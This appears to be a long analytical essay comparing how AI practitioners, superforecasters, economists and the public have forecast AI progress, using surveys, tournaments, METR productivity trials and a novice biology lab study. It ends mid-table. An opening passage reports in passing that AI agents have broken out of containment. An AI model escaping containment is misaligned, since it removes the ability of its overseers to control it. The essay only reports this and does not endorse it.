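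The case is more persuasive when it rests on what sceptics said beforehand. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that it was a warning sign if AI agents broke out of containment, or if AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson, who has worked at OpenAI, accuses some sceptics of inventing a new test each time AI passes the old one.

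Companies can also answer the charge of secrecy by giving outsiders access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If those evaluators can publish bad news, readers will depend less on what the company chooses to announce.

### How company leaders' predictions turned out

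When Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Todd, it would have been pretty accurate to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. But this rule of thumb comes from a period of unusually fast progress, when a leader who always said "soon" would have looked well informed even if they knew nothing.

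Amodei's best-known prediction fits the rule fairly well. He is a practitioner as well as an executive, having helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI (The Singju Post, 2025). In a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he predicted a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and said AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months (The Singju Post, 2025). The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. Fortune (2025) took the 90% to mean a share of all code, whoever produced it.

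*2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that checks dated forecasts, judged the 90% prediction false in September 2025 and rejected lines of code as a relevant measure. Amodei had said only that the twelve-month prediction "may" come true, so no outcome could have refuted it.

By 2026 the 90% figure was more plausible, at least for Amodei's own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they still wrote as much by hand as before, AI would be writing seven-eighths of the code, or about 88%. They almost certainly write less by hand now, so AI's share is probably above 90%. If Anthropic reached 90% by September 2026, it did so within the 18 months that Todd's rule allows. But nobody keeps a reliable count of the world's code, and most of it comes from companies that were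 slower than Anthropic to adopt AI.

Eric Schmidt, who isn't known for building models, did better with his forecast about mathematics. In July 2025 he said on a podcast that "world class mathematicians" based on AI would probably emerge "in the next one year" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Todd recounts that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Even if we count the Millennium problem as the first world-class result, Schmidt's forecast was only two months early.

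Schmidt argued that mathematics and programming use more limited languages than ordinary speech, and that a system can keep practising them without data from the outside world. He presented this as the "San Francisco consensus", the view of people who work in AI there. So he had probably borrowed much of the forecast from people with the access and experience he lacked, much as Collins borrowed his case about gravitational-wave detectors. But he thought their dates for superintelligence were too early by a factor of one and a half to two, within the range of one to three that Todd later suggested for leaders' short-term predictions.

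Some of the boldest predictions are still open, including two quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False at the deadline, probably true later at Anthropic |
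| Sam Altman, 2025 | Artificial general intelligence, "probably" | January 2029 | Open |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians | July 2026 | Right, within about two months |

Marking each prediction true or false at its deadline makes leaders look worse. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 had overestimated progress, although it cautions that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most. One forecaster had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. AI solved one nine months after the deadline. True-or-false marking treats this miss the same as one of thirty years, whereas Todd's rule measures the delay, which usually matters more to someone deciding whether to prepare for a new ability.

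### What the speaker would have said anyway

When a company is raising money, its chief executive will probably describe the next model as astonishing whether it is or not, so the statement is weak evidence (in statistical terms, its likelihood ratio is close to 1). If the same executive said that a major training run had failed, that would be stronger evidence, because an executive would have little reason to say so unless it were true.

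Actions that require a company to give something up can be good evidence for the same reason. In the discussion of Kaplan's figures, Nesov mentions that Anthropic has delayed a large pretraining run until January 2027. A company gives up far more by delaying a run than by issuing a warning, so the delay is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the danger.

A speaker's interest isn't always clear. Kaplan's figure for training computation could look like an admission, since it implies that competitors can match Claude more cheaply than they thought. But it also makes Anthropic look efficient and weakens the argument for regulating models by computation. Schmidt explained in the same podcast that, under the Biden administration, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations were supposed to need regulation. A better reason to believe Kaplan's figure is that it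 describes past training runs, so many employees would know if it were false.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Leaving a job at a successful AI company is expensive, so Coxon was probably sincere, but that doesn't make the warning correct. People already worried about AI may be more likely to join a company that talks about safety and to resign from it later in protest. Employees who leave because they became less impressed with AI rarely make the news.

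A Fortune headline that month said Amodei and Coxon agreed that something terrifying could happen within months. Coxon's agreement counts somewhat against Huang's suspicion, because Coxon no longer had a job at Anthropic to protect. But the two forecasts aren't independent, since both people had worked at the same company and may have relied on the same internal results. Coxon's knowledge of those results will also become outdated, and a year after resigning, Coxon will have to judge new models mostly from what the labs publish, like any other outsider with the same training.

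## How practitioners' forecasts have scored against those of generalists and the public

Past forecasts test a credential more directly than access or motive does. If training models makes people better at predicting AI, practitioners should have beaten other forecasters on questions whose answers are now known. Many people believe, however, that superforecasters, who specialise in forecasting rather than in any subject, beat experts even in the experts' own fields.

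### The claim that superforecasters beat experts

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb, a research consultancy, reviewed every study they could find on how skilled forecasters compare with the public and with domain experts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), they were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public, but they found surprisingly few comparisons with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

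The most famous evidence is a claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The figure comes from a study that compared the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters, with the analysts' internal prediction market. In such a market, people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The study tried about twenty ways of combining the project's forecasts, and the 30% figure is for the one that turned out to be most accurate. That method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1.

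That last step can improve a score greatly. Suppose ten forecasters each give an event a 70% chance, each for a different reason. Their average is 70%, but ten separate reasons justify more confidence than one. Doubling the log-odds turns 70% into 84%, and if the event happens, the Brier penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.02, although none of the ten has become a better forecaster. In comparisons that didn't use this method, the project's advantage disappeared. Its own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse than the analysts.

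The analysts may not have been experts in the subjects they were forecasting either. A commenter who had co-written a paper on forecasting in intelligence agencies pointed out that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

Leech and Yagudin thought expertise might matter more in machine learning, since nobody can predict scaling laws without understanding them. Instead of relying on generalists, they suggested looking for practitioners who enjoy forecasting, though they were only 40% confident in this.

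### What AI researchers predicted

The longest record of AI researchers' forecasts is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The first two waves of the survey went to authors at two leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 Grace expanded the pool to six venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers that year, paid people to respond, and kept the invitation vague so that worries about AI wouldn't influence who replied. The response rate was 15%, compared with 4% for another large survey of AI researchers. The survey is a good way to find out what publishing researchers believe, but Grace's team didn't put the same questions to superforecasters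 or the public, so readers can check the answers only against events.

Most respondents weren't specialists in forecasting AI. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecasts had machines able to do every *task* by 2047 and every *occupation* by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, consistent answers would put occupations no later than tasks, not 69 years later. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a whole job, with its responsibilities and relationships, while "task" makes them think of items on a list.

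The 69-year gap between forecasts for the task and occupation versions of the question is much larger than most differences between groups. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, AI experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. That 14-year gap reflects a difference in their views because both groups answered the same question. If one group had been asked about tasks and the other about occupations, the gap could have come from the wording instead.

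The forecasts also changed abruptly. The date for every task had hardly moved in six years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (a later analysis of the 2022 answers gives 2060). According to AI Impacts, the next survey took place only fourteen months later. Grace and colleagues report that in this survey the date for tasks was 13 years earlier, at 2047, and the date for occupations was 48 years earlier, at 2116 instead of 2164.

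OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The larger pool of respondents may explain part of the shift, but surprise probably explains most of it. If so, people in the field learned of its progress from a product launch, much as the public did.

Respondents have done better on nearer and more concrete questions. In 2016 they also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay, folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviews these predictions about six years later, concludes that the experts' overall view of the pace of progress was "just right". But errors can cancel out in an overall view, so a group that expects ten milestones and sees ten may still have been wrong about which ten.

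They did much worse on mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that in December 2024, after another year of progress, the median answer was about 2054. Kelly and colleagues report that by November 2026 AI had produced a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which settles one of the Millennium Prize problems.

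A median date leaves a 50% chance that the event happens earlier, so a miss of 28 years doesn't by itself show that a forecast was bad. A researcher who gave a 50% chance by 2054, and thought the breakthrough equally likely in each year until it came, would have put the chance at about 2.3% a year. That gives roughly 4% by November 2026 and about 7% by the end of 2027. Todd's own estimate for the end of 2027 was also about 7%, although he expected faster progress than most forecasters. A single event with a probability of 4% can happen to a good forecaster. It is more worrying that the median moved later during 2024, when models were improving quickly at mathematics.

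It would help to know whether senior researchers, much-cited ones or those at large labs were more accurate than the rest, but AI Impacts mostly describes how their beliefs differ. In 2023, the median researcher in both industry and academia gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to match humans sooner than others did. If technical knowledge were the main source of these forecasts, where someone took their first degree shouldn't make much difference.

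*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. On the mathematics question, however, the respondents underestimated progress.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants answered questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally reviewed other teams' forecasts. The organisers offered money for accurate short-term forecasts.

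By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
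| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still thought them unlikely. The four results aren't independent tests, because language models improved faster than most people expected, and this affected all four questions. A group that expected more from language models was therefore likely to do better on every one.

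The experts' higher expectations made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. On both subjects, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate when progress was fast and less accurate when it was slow. This would happen if specialists simply tended to be hopeful about the technology they study, whether or not they understood it better.

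Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to about 97th place in a group of 100 participants.

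However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Leech and Yagudin had been 95% confident that skilled forecasters beat simple models. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, but even these medians didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

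The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### Who the tournament's AI experts were

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, said the organisers looked for experts by writing to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks, and by asking their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. This left between 80 and 100 experts across all the subjects.

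Karger called the recruitment "somewhat ad hoc" and the result a convenience sample. The experts were perhaps younger than most people would expect, and some had links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger doesn't think the dropouts changed the overall results much, because the people who stayed rarely changed their minds.

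Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He said that a respectable publication on one of the risks seemed to be enough to qualify someone as an expert, and that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, which discusses his account, includes his caveat that he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, so there may have been practitioners on other teams.

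Even so, a few practitioners could not have produced the experts' lead on AI. Suppose one in ten of the AI experts had trained models, and the other nine had given the same probabilities as the superforecasters. To raise the group's average from 9.7% to 24.6%, the practitioners would have had to give those outcomes a 159% chance, which is impossible. A more plausible forecast of 50% would account for only about a quarter of the gap. So unless the group contained many more practitioners than McCluskey's account suggests, much of the lead came from people who had never trained a model. They may have followed the research more closely than the superforecasters did, or chosen to work on AI because they already expected a lot from it.

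Some analyses define "experts" even more broadly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* uses the tournament's answers about AI spending and efficiency, and its "experts" include specialists in risks other than AI. They expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 20% a year, and superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. The post compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's own figures of 34% to 91%. The two groups' forecasts were much closer to each other than to those of Epoch AI, which tracks AI spending professionally.

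### A panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

The institute fixed some of these problems in its next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in June 2025 and asks the same people for new forecasts about AI every month. The early panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

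The computer scientists and industry staff mostly agreed with the economists, which suggests that experience in machine learning did not strongly affect forecasts. The institute compared each pair of the four expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 would do so by chance if the groups held identical views, and that number could easily be higher because the comparisons overlap. Superforecasters also gave similar answers to the experts, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

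The public's median implied less progress than the experts' median on 71% of the forecasts. For example, 23% of experts but only 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI did so in 2026, so most people in both groups were wrong.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared several of its forecasts with what happened. His forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most panellists', though still far too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026. That was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

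Panellists also forecast the length of the tasks AI could complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time they take a person. Most expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Their error was smaller on adoption. Most thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over these 18 months and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. The groups' expectations of progress rose in the same order, and when progress is unusually fast, the most optimistic groups will tend to score best even if they know no more than the others. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

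Individual experts disagreed with one another much more than the professions did. The panel asked for the probability that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis settles the question, so we can score the answers.

| Position among the experts | Probability by 2040 | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 81% or more | 0.04 or less |
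| Median | 60% | 0.16 |
| Bottom quarter | 30% or less | 0.49 or more |

Knowing only that a panellist was a computer scientist or an economist would have been little help in guessing which of these rows they belonged in.

The institute asked the panel what share of its members would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario came closest to reality. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this widely quoted result as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The figure is a predicted vote share rather than a probability, since someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario presumably thinks it will probably lose.

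The panel is the best of these comparisons because everyone answers the same questions and the institute can score them repeatedly. But it provides little evidence about practitioners. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. They made up about 6% of the experts, and some of them may never have trained a model. The economists may also have agreed with the computer scientists because both groups were looking at the same published scores. If a practitioner's advantage comes from knowing unpublished results or spotting flawed benchmarks, averages over groups this broad could easily hide it.

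### Junior AI professionals and the year 2025

The AI Digest survey came closer to testing people who work in AI, although it had no comparison group. Most of its 421 forecasters found it through posts on X or the website's newsletter. 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and a fifth of those, about 60 people, had more than five years of it. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a far earlier date than researchers gave in Grace's surveys.

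The survey also invited people to give 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Readers can check the respondents' calibration using the figures from Epoch AI.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |
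| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly what calibrated forecasters should achieve. The figure is 80% without OSWorld, whose result Epoch AI revised after publishing its review. Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. This is still a good performance, because many experts in other fields give intervals that are much too narrow.

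Their revenue forecasts were much worse. One cause was that the survey gave an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for the companies' combined revenue, which was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. People who knew how quickly models improve at coding evidently didn't know how much customers would pay for it.

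Superforecasters also guessed too low, according to Todd. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for the leading labs at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out too high.

Forecasts of risk varied in accuracy. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and both rose. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many respondents doubted that models would help people with little training create such weapons, which is partly a question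 about biology. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time.

Epoch AI compared the accuracy of people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with that of people who expected them later. Those who expected them later forecast the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.39). A person's date for human-level AI was therefore little help in predicting how well they would forecast the next year's scores. The review doesn't make the same comparison for years of experience, which would have been more useful here.

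Two people with strong forecasting credentials did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters in competitions, came 14th. Neither is known for training models. But Epoch AI chose them as examples, and others with similar credentials may have ranked lower.

### Labels and hands-on experience

These projects selected people by publication, employer, profession or reputation. Those criteria are easy to check, but each covers both practitioners and people who have never run an experiment on a model.

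Grouping practitioners with other "AI experts" can hide a large advantage. Suppose practitioners give a 40% chance to something that later happens, while everyone else gives it 20%. If one expert in five is a practitioner, the expert group averages 24%. Compare 80 of these experts with 80 superforecasters who average 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 points among individual answers in each group. The difference between the groups is 4 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so a researcher would report no significant difference between experts and superforecasters.

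A group called "AI experts" may win because its members expect more from AI, and a reader may wrongly credit the win to technical knowledge. Separating the two explanations requires questions on which progress was slower than expected, such as the climate questions in the 2022 tournament and SWE-bench Verified in 2025. An analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, of an AI tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus includes others. Forecasters there underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in measures of research output such as publications. A forecaster who understood AI should have done well on both kinds of question, whereas an optimist would have done well only on the benchmark questions.

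Superforecasters also have more forecasting practice than most researchers, having written down hundreds of probabilities and learned from the results. When the two groups tie, the experts' knowledge may be making up for their lack of practice. Leech and Yagudin guessed, with 33% confidence, that expertise combined with basic forecasting training and regular practice was enough to match the best forecasters.

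A better study would ask all participants which models they had trained, how large those models were and how recently they had trained them. It would then give half the practitioners and half the outsiders the same forecasting training, and score all four groups on many questions over several years, including questions about developments that might fall short of expectations. The monthly panel already has most of what this requires, except a record of which models each participant has trained.

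The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer, but the result won't show whether any of them forecast better because of what they had learned from training models.

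## Where machine learning experience stops helping

Most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored are about what models can do. Readers often care more about the consequences, such as whether AI will take over a job, speed up scientific research or help someone build a weapon. Training models teaches a person a good deal about what models can do, but much less about these consequences.

If a professional spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on one task and AI makes that task ten times faster, the 16 hours become 1.6 and the week's work takes 25.6 hours. The professional can then do only 1.56 times as much work. If checking the AI's output takes four hours, the gain falls to 1.35 times. A machine learning practitioner might be able to say when the tenfold gain will come, but estimating the 16 hours and the four hours requires knowledge of the job.

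Other facts about the job matter too. An employer will compare the cost of the AI, including the cost of checking its work, with the cost of a person. Someone has to be liable when the AI makes a mistake, and in some jobs the law requires a licensed person to do the work. Customers and staff may be slow to change their habits. Employment can rise even if AI lets each worker do more, because people may buy much more of a service when it gets cheaper.

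### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

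The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Gans considers the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from scans to be within Hinton's expertise. The advice to stop training radiologists depended on many other things that were outside it. Hinton's remark about having plenty of radiologists was also a claim about the labour market, which people don't learn about by designing neural networks.

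Even the technical prediction was too early. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The ten-year date, which arrived in 2026, is harder to judge because beating radiologists at spotting one disease is much easier than beating them at everything a scan might show. Hinton now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

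*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings for radiologists, and a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had grown by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

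Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives several reasons, and none of them concerns how well a model reads images.

| What a forecaster had to know | Radiology in the United States |
|---|---|
| How the work is done | Radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures |
| Costs and demand | AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce, so doctors order more of them |
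| Liability | It is unclear how to hold an AI responsible for a missed diagnosis |
| Regulation | Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers, pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading |
| Habits | Some radiologists say that distressed patients need a person with them |

Demand may matter most. Radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The company Rad AI says its tool for writing the conclusions of radiology reports saves close to an hour a shift. On an eight-hour shift, that would let a radiologist handle about 14% more work, which is less than the growth in cases.

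Following Hinton's advice would have done harm even if his forecast had been off by only a few years. A residency in radiology takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, there would have been no new radiologists from about 2022. If radiologists work for 30 years and one in thirty retires each year, five years without new graduates would have shrunk the profession by about a sixth. Hospitals ignored the advice, but some students apparently chose other careers because of such predictions. The New Republic's writer, a resident physician, knows at least a few who did.

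Radiology is a famous example partly because the prediction failed visibly. An ageing population and wider health insurance would have raised demand for scans anyway, and few other jobs have a payment rule that requires a licensed person to do the final reading.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Hinton was predicting the future of a job he didn't do. Machine learning researchers might make better predictions about programming, since most of them program. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial for METR, the organisation that later assessed Anthropic's research.

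The researchers paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

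Becker and colleagues also described the experiment in detail to 54 machine learning experts, some from leading labs, and 34 economics experts, and offered both groups money for accurate predictions. Here is what each group's prediction would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | An hour's task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
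| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The machine learning experts did no better than the economists, and both did worse than the developers. But the developers still believed that AI had saved them time after weeks of evidence that it hadn't. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, though, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from experience help explain this, because a developer finds out how long a task took but never how long it would have taken if they had made the opposite choice about using AI.

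Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and much of the knowledge they required wasn't written down. The AI was also unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Most of these explanations concern the projects and the developers, which is why knowing the models wasn't enough.

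The estimate is rough because there were only 16 developers, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI might well speed up people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

The result was soon out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers refused to take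 part at all, although the lower pay of $50 an hour may also have put them off.

When a trial loses the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but that the *value* of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. Both can be true if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

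*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's newest experiment, which compares two AI models with each other rather than AI with no AI. People had eight hours to speed up a program for training models, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

The best estimate for a whole company comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October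 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, though Tadepalli's objection was about extra computation for experiments. Still, citing the 2025 slowdown as evidence about today's tools is as large a mistake as the one the experts made.

### Novices in a laboratory

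Biosecurity specialists worry that AI will help untrained people make dangerous viruses. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and the leading language models, without the usual biosecurity filters, and the other half could use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. The main question was how many would complete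 three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

In a wet lab trial, only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, and five of the 76 without it. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial's planners had made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

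| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
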